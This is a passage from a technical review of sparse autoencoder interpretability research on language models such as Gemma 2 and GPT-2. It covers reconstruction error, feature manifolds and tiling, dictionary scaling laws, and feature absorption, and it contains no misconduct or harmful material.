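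However, the error is also a linear function of the activation if a latent's coefficient is always 10% too small. The Gemma Scope reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the real activations, but this shrinkage explains only part of the result. If the map had only been undoing the shrinkage, the cosine similarity between its predictions and the activations would have been close to 1, but it was about 0.5.

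Missing features would also make the length of the error predictable from the activation. If the error is a sum of perpendicular features that are each either absent or present at a fixed strength $s_i$, its squared length is the sum of $s_i^2$ over the features present. The sum of all the missing directions, each multiplied by its strength, is a vector whose dot product with the activation is exactly this squared length. Real features overlap and vary in strength, so the prediction is less exact. Simpler predictors, such as the length of the activation, the number of active latents or the model's loss on the token, predicted the size of the error much less well than the activation did. The identity of the token did better than the activation only in the first few layers.

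Engels and colleagues also compared dictionaries of different sizes for the same layer of Gemma 2 9B, all with an L0 of about 60. Multiplying a small dictionary's squared error on each token by one constant gave a good prediction of a larger dictionary's error. Large dictionaries therefore mostly do badly on the same tokens as small ones, and a researcher can estimate which tokens these will be before training the larger dictionary.

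### Linear and nonlinear error

Engels and colleagues divide the error into linear error, which is the part the map predicts, and nonlinear error, which is the rest. They measure nonlinear error as a share of the activation's total variance. In the middle layers of both Gemma models, nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew at a fixed L0, even though the total error fell. Allowing more active latents reduced nonlinear error. It also fell somewhat in some other layers as dictionaries grew, but Gemma Scope has too few SAEs for those layers to confirm the trend.

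If the nonlinear part of the error stays constant as dictionaries grow, the error should become less predictable, and it did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small dictionary leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, half of it linear and half nonlinear. If a larger dictionary leaves 20% unexplained and the nonlinear part is still 15%, the linear part has fallen from 15% to 5%, which is a quarter of the remaining error. Any features the larger dictionary added must have come from the linear part, because only that part shrank.

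Engels and colleagues extrapolated both trends to dictionaries larger than those Google had trained. The total error levelled off above the nonlinear error, which suggests that some linear error would remain however large the dictionary. They suspect that this remainder is dense structure and that the autoencoder introduces most of the nonlinear error.

They tested this interpretation on artificial activations whose contents they knew. These were reconstructions from a dictionary of about 16,000 latents, so each was a sparse sum of known directions. They passed them through the same autoencoder and removed latents to imitate unlearned features. They also added noise to the artificial activations to imitate dense structure, and to the new reconstructions to imitate introduced error. Their estimate of dense structure had a correlation of 0.98 with the noise in the activations, and their estimate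 of introduced error had a correlation of 0.90 with the noise in the reconstructions. The method did not work as expected on artificial activations built from random directions, so it depends on how the features are arranged.

One reason to expect this is that a linear map can isolate missing features only if they lie mostly in directions that the learned features use little. If the missing features are independent of the learned ones, are spread over all directions in the same way as them, and account for 20% of the variance, the best linear map can predict only about 20% of their contribution, because learned features account for most of the variation in every direction. Some of the nonlinear error may therefore consist of ordinary features. In the middle layers, these would mostly have to be features that even the largest Gemma Scope dictionaries had not learned, which is what Olah's note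 would lead one to expect.

### Three tests of the split

Engels and colleagues tested whether the two kinds of error really differ. They first repeated the length prediction separately for each kind, using 329 SAEs. The nonlinear error's length was clearly harder to predict than the linear error's, which suggests that the nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features. The length of the whole activation was almost perfectly predictable, as expected if the activation is mostly a sum of nearly perpendicular features.

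They then trained separate SAEs on the linear and nonlinear errors of one dictionary of about 16,000 latents, where the two errors were about equal in size. The SAE trained on linear error left 54% of its variance unexplained, and the one trained on nonlinear error left 59%. They used Llama 3.1 70B to describe a thousand latents from each SAE and predict when they were active. Its predictions were about five percentage points better for latents from the linear error.

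Both differences are in the expected direction, but they are small. A sparse dictionary could still explain 41% of the nonlinear error. And if the linear error were mostly features that lacked a latent, one might expect a new dictionary to explain more than 46% of it.

In the last test, they replaced activations in Gemma 2 9B with the reconstruction plus either its linear or its nonlinear error, and measured how much the model's predictions improved. Each kind of error helped roughly in proportion to its size, though linear error may have helped slightly more than expected. Leaving out the nonlinear error therefore makes the model's predictions worse.

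### Two attempts to reduce nonlinear error

The amortization gap is the difference in quality between the encoder's fast guess and the best sparse code (*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, 2026). If poor guesses caused the nonlinear error, a better encoder should reduce it.

Engels and colleagues tried this with gradient pursuit, which keeps the dictionary fixed and searches for a good code for each activation, greedily adding latents until it has as many as the encoder used. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5%, but the nonlinear error barely changed. They suspect that the search mainly corrected simple problems such as shrinkage. A greedy search does not always find the best code, so it may have missed other encoder mistakes. Still, the result suggests that better encoders alone won't remove most of the nonlinear error. Introduced error could remain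 if the latents' directions are wrong, as they were when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained autoencoders with too few active latents.

The other attempt used information from earlier in the model. Google had also trained SAEs on the parts that add up to the residual stream at a given layer: the stream at the previous layer, the output of a block of neurons, and the output of attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. Engels and colleagues fitted linear maps from those SAEs' reconstructions to the error at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The maps predicted 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error and 6% to 10% of the total error. The reconstruction at layer 20 predicted 50% of the nonlinear error, but the researchers warn that this may be misleading because the error is partly calculated from that reconstruction.

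### Are SAE errors worse than random ones?

Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, replaced each activation in GPT-2 small with either its SAE reconstruction or a random point equally far from the original. Gurnee measured the damage by KL divergence, which is zero if the model's predicted probabilities don't change and grows as they move further from the originals. In the residual stream, the reconstructions caused between 2.2 and 4.5 times as much divergence as the random points, depending on the layer. For SAEs trained on the outputs of attention, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

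Shrinkage did not explain the difference. Errors building up over many tokens did not explain it either, because the reconstructions still did more than twice as much damage as random points when Gurnee changed a single token. When Gurnee compared individual reconstructions with 500 random points each, some reconstructions did about as much damage as the random points, while others did far more. The gap was not systematically larger for rare tokens than for common ones.

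Commenters on the post offered explanations that were less worrying for SAEs. One argued that a random change is almost perpendicular to every direction that later layers read, so it changes each reading only slightly and the model can filter it out. On this view, an SAE error would be concentrated on a few real features, and could do more damage because the dictionary had found the right directions. Gurnee replied that the large variation suggested a more complicated explanation. Another commenter suggested that the reconstruction might leave out whole features. Others thought random points were an unfair comparison, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others.

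Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, tested this last objection. They confirmed Gurnee's result for random directions, then tried more realistic ones, each made by taking the difference between two other activations from the model. If activations are sums of features, this difference is also a combination of feature directions, with any constant offset cancelled. They avoided subtracting the activation they were changing, because this removes information the model is using and does extra damage. Changes along the realistic directions usually did about as much damage as SAE errors of the same size. The two were nearly equal in layer 6, but the match varied in other layers, and the paper does not explain why.

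SAE errors are therefore not unusually harmful compared with other changes along directions the model uses. But this also means that they lie largely along those directions, so they probably contain information that matters to the model. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, found another sign that SAE latents leave something out. Real activations are surrounded by a plateau, a region in which small changes hardly affect the output. Artificial activations built from SAE latents had no such plateau, even when their sparsity and the angles between their latents resembled those of real ones.

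*ReSAE* (2026) removed a linearly predictable component from activations before training SAEs on the rest. On the open model Pythia-1.4B, these SAEs explained less variance than ordinary ones, but the model's predictions were better when reconstructions replaced the activations at several layers at once. Explained variance can also mislead if some activations are extremely large in one direction. If a single direction carries 99.9% of the variance, a dictionary that reconstructs only that direction leaves 0.1% unexplained but may still have the wrong latents. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that when activations all lie along one line, infinitely many TopK autoencoders can reconstruct them perfectly, including pairs whose latents point in almost perpendicular directions.

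### A grammar rule in the error

In *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, Kutsyk, Hua and colleagues used subject-verb agreement to look for information in the error. They gave Gemma 2 2B phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the next verb must agree with "girls". They split the residual stream at each layer into latents and an error, then replaced the errors at the last token with their dataset averages in all but the last two layers. The score fell to 0.13, on a scale where 1 is the intact model's performance and 0 is its performance with every latent and error replaced by its average. Restoring about 25 latents in layers 18 and 19 to their normal values raised the score to between 0.75 and 0.85.

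The errors in earlier layers therefore contained information that the model needed to compute those later latents. Subject-verb agreement is very common, so rarity is a poor explanation for why so many dictionaries in a row missed it. Kutsyk and colleagues suspect that the cause is cross-layer superposition, and that the SAEs fail to recognise a feature the model has only partly built. They also consider whether the errors contain intermediate features, or older versions of features that the model now relies on less. Their results are preliminary and do not settle which explanation is right.

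The team also trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a vector, to see whether some kinds of information were easier to find in the error than in the full activation. The first probes did slightly better on the error, but with a better training method, probes on the full activation did best. The error did contain information, but the team had no evidence that separating the error from the activation made that information easier to read.

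### Training a second dictionary on the error

If part of the error consists of unlearned features, a second dictionary trained on that error should find some of them. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, tried this on chemistry texts, Russian texts and United Nations debates. They started with general-purpose SAEs for two open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They kept these SAEs fixed and trained a separate second SAE on the errors for each type of text. Each second SAE had only 1,024 latents, about five of which were active on each token.

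The table gives the variance explained before and after they added the second SAE. The last column, calculated from their figures, is the share of the original error that the second SAE recovered.

| Text | Model | Before | After | Error recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Qwen | 57.1% | 71.6% | 34% |
| Chemistry | Llama | 55.1% | 70.2% | 34% |
| Russian | Qwen | 45.5% | 72.5% | 50% |
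| Russian | Llama | 65.7% | 71.3% | 16% |
| UN debates | Qwen | 69.3% | 77.4% | 26% |
| UN debates | Llama | 66.8% | 75.6% | 27% |

The model's predictions improved too. On Russian text, Qwen's loss with the reconstruction fell from 4.72 to 2.06. On ordinary English text, the second SAE changed explained variance by less than 1%. The new chemistry latents included ones for hydrogen and for the stability of compounds, and the most similar latents in the original dictionary mostly had unrelated meanings.

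These results show that a sparse dictionary can learn much of the error on specialised text. They are less informative about the error on ordinary text. The original Qwen dictionary explained 71.9% of the variance on general text, and the second SAE brought chemistry and Russian up to about the same level by filling gaps left by the original training data. About 28% of the variance on general text was still unexplained.

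Training on the error was not essential either. Koriagin and colleagues also added 1,024 new latents to the original dictionary and trained only those on the specialised text. This explained about as much variance as training on the error did, though with more active latents per token. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows that adding two SAEs' reconstructions is the same as using one larger dictionary that contains both sets of latents, so the two approaches lead to similar models.

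Retraining the whole Qwen dictionary on one type of text recovered more of the original error on that text, between 51% and 69%. It also reduced explained variance on general text from about 72% to between 45% and 52%. With the same number of latents, the dictionary could represent each specialised subject well, but it lost much of what it had represented elsewhere.

### Dictionaries for medicine

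In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained dictionaries only on medical questions and answers, using layer 20 of the two Gemma 2 models. Compared with Gemma Scope SAEs of similar size and sparsity, the medical dictionaries explained about 15–20% more variance and did less damage to the models' predictions. They had latents for topics such as infectious mononucleosis and taste sensations, whereas many of the Gemma Scope latents active on the same material stood for common words such as "often" or "get".

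The data covered a narrow range of medical writing. About 94% of the 195,000 examples came from one collection of entrance-exam questions, and O'Neill and colleagues put all 195,000 into the same format. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning what exam questions look like.

O'Neill and colleagues also repeated the linear prediction of the error on Gemma 2 9B. A linear map predicted less of the medical dictionaries' error than of Gemma Scope's, as one would expect if the medical dictionaries had learned features that the general ones lacked. The researchers concluded that a dictionary of reasonable size can learn all the features needed for one subject. The medical dictionaries recovered much of the linear error, but they had more nonlinear error than the Gemma Scope SAEs, even though their total error was smaller.

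## Curved features: why extra latents may not find new features

A curved feature, which researchers call a feature manifold, has values that lie along a curve or surface in activation space, whereas an ordinary feature has one direction and varies only in strength. A sparse sum of fixed directions cannot express a curved feature exactly, so curved features may cause some of the error that stayed roughly constant as Gemma 2's dictionaries grew. A large dictionary might also use many of its latents on a few common curved features, leaving fewer for features it has not yet learned.

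### Days of the week

The best-known example is the circle on which GPT-2 places the days of the week in calendar order, with Sunday next to Monday. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found it in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They grouped latents of existing SAEs that point in similar directions, then looked at the part of each activation that a group reconstructs. Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, one gave the circle of days, another a circle of months, and a third the years of the twentieth century. The days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B.

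Engels and colleagues count a feature as truly multi-dimensional only if no rotation splits it into parts that are independent or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might be independent, which would make them two ordinary features. Breeds of dog might also be separate features, each with its own direction, that never occur together. The two coordinates of a circle are not independent, because the horizontal one leaves only two possible values for the vertical one.

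Mistral 7B also uses its circle to do arithmetic with days. It correctly answered 31 of 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". The researchers moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 has a circle too but answered only 8 of the 49 correctly, so having a circle is not enough to do the arithmetic.

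It is less clear whether the space between two days means anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved Mistral's activation a little towards Sunday, which suggests a continuous representation of time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) dispute this in *Spokes, not a Ring*. In Llama 3.1 8B, clock times moved activations by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", moved activations about as far as clock times did. Pushing an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time for a train by about a minute at most, whereas an equally large push in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

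Gupta and colleagues also examined ordinary web text. After they removed the shifts that the surrounding words cause in all seven days alike, the activations formed seven clusters with few activations between them. They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. They tested only days of the week, and a concept that varies continuously, such as colour, may behave differently.

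If they are right, seven latents are enough for the days of the week, one pointing at each cluster. The days of the week are an example of a feature manifold, but they are unlikely to use up all the latents in a large dictionary.

### Covering a curve with straight directions

A continuous circle leaves more room for extra latents. Suppose a feature's values are spread evenly around a circle of radius one. Four latents, pointing right, up, left and down, reconstruct every point exactly, using at most two at a time. So do $m$ evenly spaced latents for any larger $m$, because every point lies between two neighbouring directions. The average L1 norm of the code is then

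$$\frac{\tan(\pi/m)}{\pi/m}$$

This is 1.27 for four latents, 1.05 for eight and 1.006 for 24, and it can never fall below 1. Reconstruction is perfect in all three cases, so only the sparsity penalty favours the larger sets. Each latent is active on half of the circle when there are four, but on only a twelfth of it when there are 24. Covering a manifold with many narrow latents is called tiling.

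Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty on a circle and found that the latents tiled it. Adding latents kept lowering the loss slightly until the dictionary had dozens of them. The additional latents did not represent new features, since the data contained only one.

Manifolds with more dimensions can take up far more latents. Halving the distance between neighbouring latents requires twice as many latents on a curve, four times as many on a surface, and $2^d$ times as many on a manifold of $d$ dimensions. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) uses the corresponding rule for neural networks that approximate a function piece by piece. The error falls as $m^{-c/d}$, where $m$ is the number of pieces and $c$ is at least 2 if the approximation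 is constant within each piece, or at least 4 if it is linear. With $c=4$ and 20 dimensions, the error falls as $m^{-0.2}$, so halving it requires 32 times as many pieces.

### Dividing latents among features

Brill's paper describes how a neural network might divide its capacity among many manifolds. Michaud and colleagues adapted this model to sparse autoencoders. They assume that every latent responds to only one feature, that its direction lies in the space that feature occupies, and that different features occupy perpendicular spaces. Real features overlap, and feature absorption breaks the first assumption, but the assumptions let them write the expected loss as a sum with one term per feature:

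$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(m_i), \qquad \sum_i m_i=n$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of inputs on which feature $i$ is present, $m_i$ is the number of latents given to it, and $L_i$ is the loss on that feature when it is present, including both reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty. Training then amounts to choosing the $m_i$ that minimize the sum.

If no feature is curved, one latent reconstructs a feature perfectly and a second adds nothing. The best dictionary therefore gives one latent to each of the $n$ most common features, and every new latent represents a new feature. This agrees with the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, which covered common concepts before rare ones.

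For curved features, the model uses two power laws. Frequency falls with rank as $p_i\propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, so a larger $\alpha$ means that rare features are rarer. The loss on each feature falls as $L(m)=m^{-\beta}$, so a smaller $\beta$ means that tiling pays off slowly but for longer. Adding one more latent to feature $i$ reduces the total loss by about

$$\beta\,p_i\,m_i^{-(1+\beta)}$$

In the best allocation, this reduction is the same for every feature that has latents, since otherwise moving a latent from one feature to another would lower the loss. Solving for $m_i$ gives

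$$m_i\;\propto\;p_i^{1/(1+\beta)}\;\propto\;i^{-q},\qquad q=\frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}$$

The number of features found, $F$, is the rank at which the allocation drops to about one latent. Setting $m_F=1$ gives $m_i=(F/i)^q$, and adding these up gives the size of the dictionary:

$$n=F^{q}\sum_{i=1}^{F} i^{-q}$$

What happens next depends on whether $q$ is above or below one, and therefore on which of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ is larger.

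- If $\beta>\alpha$, then $q$ is below one and the sum grows roughly as $F^{1-q}/(1-q)$. This makes $F\approx(1-q)\,n$, so the number of features found grows in proportion to the dictionary.
- If $\beta<\alpha$, then $q$ is above one and the sum approaches a constant however large $F$ becomes. The number of features found then grows only as $n^{1/q}$, which is $n^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$.

If $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, then $q=4/3$ and $F$ grows as $n^{0.75}$. With the constants set to one, a dictionary with a million latents contains about 32,000 features, and one with a hundred million latents contains a million. The second dictionary is 100 times larger but contains only 32 times as many features, so the ratio of features to latents falls from 3.2% to 1%.

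Setting the constants to one overestimates the number of features. Keeping the sum gives about 12,000 and 390,000 features, and the most common feature takes up more than a quarter of all the latents.

If we swap the two exponents, so that $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=1$, a million latents find about 250,000 features, and a hundred million find about 25 million. Yet the total loss falls as $n^{-0.5}$ both before and after the swap, because the smaller exponent sets the rate. A smooth scaling law therefore can't show whether a growing dictionary is finding new features or tiling old ones.

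Michaud and colleagues also simulated a case in which only the most common feature is a manifold and every other feature needs just one latent. They set $\alpha$ to 0.5 and made $\beta$ much smaller. A dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features, so about 97 million latents went to the one manifold.

### Which regime are real dictionaries in?

The answer depends on $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and neither is known. To estimate $\alpha$, Michaud and colleagues ranked the latents of two Gemma Scope SAEs by how often they were active. Between the 100th and the 10,000th latent, frequency fell as rank to the power $-0.74$ in a dictionary of about 16,000 latents, and $-0.57$ in one of about 32,000. They took this to mean that $\alpha$ is roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But in their model, feature frequency falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, so if each latent matched one feature, $1+\alpha$ would be between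 0.57 and 0.74, and $\alpha$ would be negative. Any positive $\beta$ would then keep discovery proportional to dictionary size.

Tiling makes the frequency curve less steep, because it replaces one very common feature with many latents that are each active only occasionally. A shallow curve could therefore mean either that rare features are fairly common or that the dictionary has already split up its common ones. This makes it less reassuring than it would be if latents matched features one to one.

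Scaling laws for language models offer a second way to estimate $\alpha$. If a model improves by learning features in order of frequency, which is speculative, then the published exponents of 0.07 and 0.34 are estimates of $\alpha$.

In the Sonnet experiment, the frequency at which a concept became likely to have a latent fell roughly in proportion to $1/n_{\text{live}}$. In the capacity model, this threshold falls as $n^{-(1+\min(\alpha,\beta))}$, so the result suggests that either $\alpha$ or $\beta$ is close to zero, but not which one. The dictionaries were finding features efficiently if it is $\alpha$, but not if it is $\beta$.

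To measure $\beta$, Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders on artificial manifolds. On hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions, where every point is the same distance from the centre, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. Its slope gave a $\beta$ of about 0.05, which is below all the positive estimates of $\alpha$. The loss must eventually stop falling, because $L$ includes a sparsity penalty that never disappears. At the penalty weight they used, the loss on a point of length one cannot fall below about 0.098. But the loss could keep falling through every dictionary size that is practical to train.

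When the distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss instead stopped improving at about $2d$ latents, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. The autoencoder had apparently learned one latent for each direction along each axis, like the four latents on the circle.

Real feature manifolds probably do vary in this way. In GPT-2's circle of days, distance from the centre reflects how strongly the feature is present, so the full shape is closer to a cone. Olah argues in notes for Anthropic that this should be true of feature manifolds in general, with each point extending into a ray as the feature grows stronger. Michaud and colleagues consider this the best argument that tiling is not a serious problem in practice.

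The argument may depend on the encoder. A ReLU latent is active on one side of a straight boundary. If the boundary is 0.9 from the centre, it cuts off an arc of about 52 degrees from a circle of radius 1 and 127 degrees from one of radius 2, and it misses a circle of radius 0.5. So a ReLU latent cannot respond to the same narrow range of angles when the feature's strength (the radius) varies. The sparsity penalty would still favour narrower latents if the encoder could produce them. A TopK encoder may be able to, because it chooses latents by comparing them with one another, and making an activation longer does not change which latent's direction is closest to it. Michaud and colleagues ran this test with ReLU and JumpReLU encoders.

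They also looked for direct signs of tiling in real dictionaries. If a hundred latents were spaced evenly around a circle, each would have a cosine similarity of 0.998 with its neighbours. In Gemma Scope SAEs for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, latents were more similar to their nearest neighbours than random directions are, but few were almost identical. Some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 latents with a similarity above 0.97. In the one the researchers checked, every such latent had a dead latent as its nearest neighbour, so these latents were not tiling anything together. An SAE for the vision model Inception v1 did have many nearly parallel latents, though these might have been accidental duplicates.

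This makes it unlikely that most Gemma Scope latents are crowded onto a few simple curves. It is weaker evidence about high-dimensional manifolds, where thousands of latents can fit without being close together. Michaud and colleagues leave open which regime real dictionaries are in.

### Curves in Llama's dictionaries

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied how trained dictionaries represent particular manifolds. They collected activations from a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B for concepts that vary along a range, such as temperatures, ages, years and colours, and found that the activations lay on smooth curves and surfaces. They then trained five kinds of SAE on the same layer, including ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU designs, with 64, 128 or 256 active latents.

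An efficient dictionary would cover each manifold with a small, fixed group of latents, about one for each dimension of the space containing the manifold. To test whether the dictionaries did this, the researchers added latents one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The explained variance kept rising well past the number of dimensions, so the dictionaries were using more latents than they needed.

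The latents did not divide the manifolds neatly either. Some latents for years responded to a particular final digit, and so were active once every ten years, while others responded to the decade. Latents for days of the week specialised in particular days. Several latents often covered overlapping parts of the same curve, which Bhalla and colleagues call dilution to distinguish it from a clean division. The reconstruction still contains the curve, but reading one latent at a time would not reveal it.

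They reproduced this with 48 artificial manifolds, including circles, spheres and spirals, and dictionaries of 512 latents. Small groups of latents covered the manifolds best when about four latents were active on each input. When fewer were active, the dictionaries split the manifolds into pieces, and when more were active, some were redundant. The number of active latents therefore affects how a dictionary represents curved features, as well as whether it mixes separate features.

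Bhalla and colleagues also found that similarity of direction was a poor guide to which latents belonged to the same manifold. Whether latents tended to be active together or to exclude one another was a better guide. This makes the Gemma Scope similarity test less reassuring, since latents can share a manifold without being nearly parallel. But the new experiment used only two dictionary sizes and did not measure how the number of latents per manifold grew between them. It shows that real dictionaries use extra latents on curves, but the problem in the capacity model depends on how quickly that use grows.

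### Scaling laws for 68 layers

OpenAI fitted its scaling law for GPT-4 at a single layer. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, asked whether the same law holds throughout a model, and whether the shape of the activations explains any differences. They used 844 Gemma Scope SAEs, covering all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and all 42 of Gemma 2 9B. For each layer, they estimated how fast the reconstruction error falls as the dictionary grows, expressed as an exponent $a$ in

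$$L\propto n^{-a}$$

At 50 active latents, the exponent started high in the earliest layers, fell to a low in the middle, and rose to a peak about five sixths of the way through. The peak was within about 0.03 of the 0.181 that OpenAI's law gives for GPT-4 at the same relative depth and sparsity. At three layers of the smaller model that the researchers studied more closely, the exponent ranged from 0.12 to 0.23. Halving the error therefore takes about 20 times as many latents in one layer and more than 300 times as many in another, so a scaling law from one layer is a poor guide to the rest of the model.

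Zaher and colleagues compared these exponents with measures of the activations' shape, of which the most relevant here are intrinsic dimension and curvature. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which activations vary locally, and they estimated it from the distances between each activation and its two nearest neighbours. To measure curvature, they fitted one flat space to an activation's 30 nearest neighbours and another to its 200 nearest. The activations count as strongly curved if much more of the variance lies outside the flat fit in the larger group. Zaher and colleagues measured shape and reconstruction error on separate sets of text.

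Curvature was the best single predictor of the exponent, accounting for 98% of its variation between layers in the smaller model and 93% in the larger one. Higher curvature went with slower improvement. Since many things change with depth, Zaher and colleagues also left out blocks of neighbouring layers, along with the layers next to them, and tried to predict the exponents in each block from the remaining layers. Curvature and dimension together explained 83% of the variation in these held-out blocks in the smaller model and 96% in the larger one. The best formula based only on depth explained 18% in the larger model and did worse than guessing the average in the smaller one. But a flexible curve in depth fitted to all the layers at once left so little variation unexplained that geometry could not predict the remainder.

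These measurements describe all the activations at a layer together rather than any single feature, so a layer can look curved without containing a curved feature. For example, near the point where two straight lines cross, an activation's closest neighbours may all lie on its own line, while a wider neighbourhood includes points on both. The measure would register this as curvature. Ordinary features that switch on and off between inputs could make a layer look curved in the same way.

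### Dimension and curvature varied separately

In Gemma, layers with high curvature also tend to have high dimension, so the two effects are hard to separate. Zaher and colleagues therefore built 150 artificial manifolds with between 4 and 16 dimensions inside a 128-dimensional space. Each began as a flat patch, which they bent by an amount chosen independently of its dimension, leaving 13 flat. They trained TopK autoencoders with 32 active latents on each manifold, at five dictionary sizes from 256 to 4,096, using the same stopping rule.

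Their main analysis covers the 113 curved manifolds with at least seven dimensions. A manifold with $d$ dimensions has $d$ flat directions and at most $d(d+1)/2$ directions in which it first bends. The total is at most $6+21=27$ for six dimensions and $7+28=35$ for seven, so 32 active latents are enough to cover all of these directions in manifolds with fewer than seven dimensions. The table gives the share of variation ($R^2$) that each property explained.

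| | Dimension alone | Curvature alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast error falls with size | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Error at 4,096 latents | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.76 |

Dimension mainly determined how fast the error fell as the dictionary grew, as Brill's rule would suggest, while curvature mainly determined how much error remained at the largest dictionary size. The autoencoders reconstructed the flat manifolds with less than 0.002% error.

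This differs from the Gemma results, in which curvature predicted the rate, probably because the Gemma exponents were fitted without an error floor. Suppose one part of the error falls from 0.20 to 0.10 as the dictionary grows, while another part stays at 0.10. The first part has halved, but the total has fallen by only a third, so a fit without a floor gives too small an exponent. At the three layers of Gemma 2 2B where the exponent had ranged from 0.23 to 0.12, fits with a floor gave exponents between 0.38 and 0.40, and the layers differed mostly in their floors.

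Only six layers, three in each model, had SAEs of enough different sizes to fit a floor. Most of the others had only two dictionary sizes, which is enough to draw a slope but not to see whether the curve levels off. Among these six, the layers with higher dimension and curvature had higher floors within each model. This is the expected order, but a random order would match it in both models one time in 36.

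The fitted floors may also have been raised by training the largest SAEs too little relative to the smallest. Google trained the SAEs with a million latents on 16 billion tokens. If it had started from the number of tokens used for the smallest SAEs and followed OpenAI's trend for GPT-4, the figure would have been about 60 billion. Some of the largest SAEs had more error than smaller ones at the same sparsity, and Zaher and colleagues left those results out of the fits.

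None of this proves that an error floor would remain in an infinitely large dictionary. An appendix to *The Geometric Wall* argues that one would, because a few active latents span a flat space and a curved manifold always bends away from it. But the gap between the two depends on how far an activation is from the nearest latents, and that distance shrinks as the dictionary grows. In the limit, the dictionary becomes a lookup table and the gap disappears. The paper's conclusion claims only that the error due to curvature falls slowly over the dictionary sizes people can train.

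## First-letter features: how a general feature gets lost in a larger dictionary

Extra latents can capture new features or tile old ones, but they can also damage features that a smaller dictionary had captured. This damage is usually hard to measure, because nobody has a complete list of the inputs on which a latent should be active. Spelling is an exception, since anyone can check whether a word begins with S. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, used first letters to test hundreds of SAEs. They found that latents that seem to stand for a letter are inactive on some words that begin with it, because latents for those particular words represent the letter instead. They called this feature absorption.

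### A task with a known answer

Chanin and colleagues worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B and the Gemma Scope dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. They prompted the model with a few solved examples, such as "tartan" followed by the letter T, and then asked for the first letter of a new word. Gemma usually answered correctly. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the residual stream at the new word. They used the direction of the probe's weights in activation space as the reference for that letter.

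They then looked for the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's. For most letters, one or two latents clearly stood out. They scored these latents with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a classifier has both high precision (most of its positive answers are correct) and high recall (it finds most of the true cases). The letter latents scored lower than the probes in every dictionary. Latents in sparser dictionaries had high precision but low recall, while those in less sparse dictionaries had low precision but high recall.

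### The missing S in "short"

One dictionary for layer 3, with 16,000 latents and an average L0 of 59, has a latent for words that begin with S. Its F1 is 0.81, so it misses at most about a third of the words it should find. It misses "short", for example, although the probe classifies that word correctly and Gemma can spell it. A different latent is active on that word, one for "short", "SHORT" and other variants.

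The "short" latent's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the S latent's. But the "short" latent activates about five times as strongly, so it adds roughly as much of the letter's direction to the reconstruction as the S latent normally would.

Chanin and colleagues tested whether Gemma uses this by setting one latent at a time to zero and measuring the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other 25. Removing the "short" latent lowered this difference by more than 6, while no other latent changed it by as much as 0.5. After they took the probe's direction out of the "short" latent, removing what was left had no significant effect. Gemma was therefore getting the first letter of "short" from the part of this latent that points along the probe's direction.

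### Why absorption lowers the loss

We call "starts with S" the parent feature and "short" the child, because the child is never present without the parent. Let their directions $p$ and $c$ be perpendicular unit vectors, and let each feature have strength 1 when present. Suppose that 20% of inputs contain only the parent and 5% contain both.

A dictionary with one latent along $p$ and one along $c$ needs both of them to reconstruct a child input. A dictionary with latents along $p$ and $p+c$ needs only one:

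$$p+c \;=\; 1\cdot p+1\cdot c \;=\; \sqrt2\cdot\frac{p+c}{\sqrt2}$$

| | Latents along $p$ and $c$ | Latents along $p$ and $p+c$ |
|---|---|---|
| Active latents on a child input | 2 | 1 |
| Average L0 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Average L1 penalty | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

For this to work, the parent latent must be inactive on child inputs. Its encoder can do this by using the direction $p-c$, which gives a score of 1 on $p$ and $1-1=0$ on $p+c$. The latent's decoder direction is still $p$, so a researcher who checked only the decoder would find nothing wrong.

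Absorption can also develop gradually. Suppose the child latent points along $c+\delta p$, and the parent latent's activation on child inputs falls to $1-\delta$. Reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$ between 0 and 1, and the L1 penalty on a child input is
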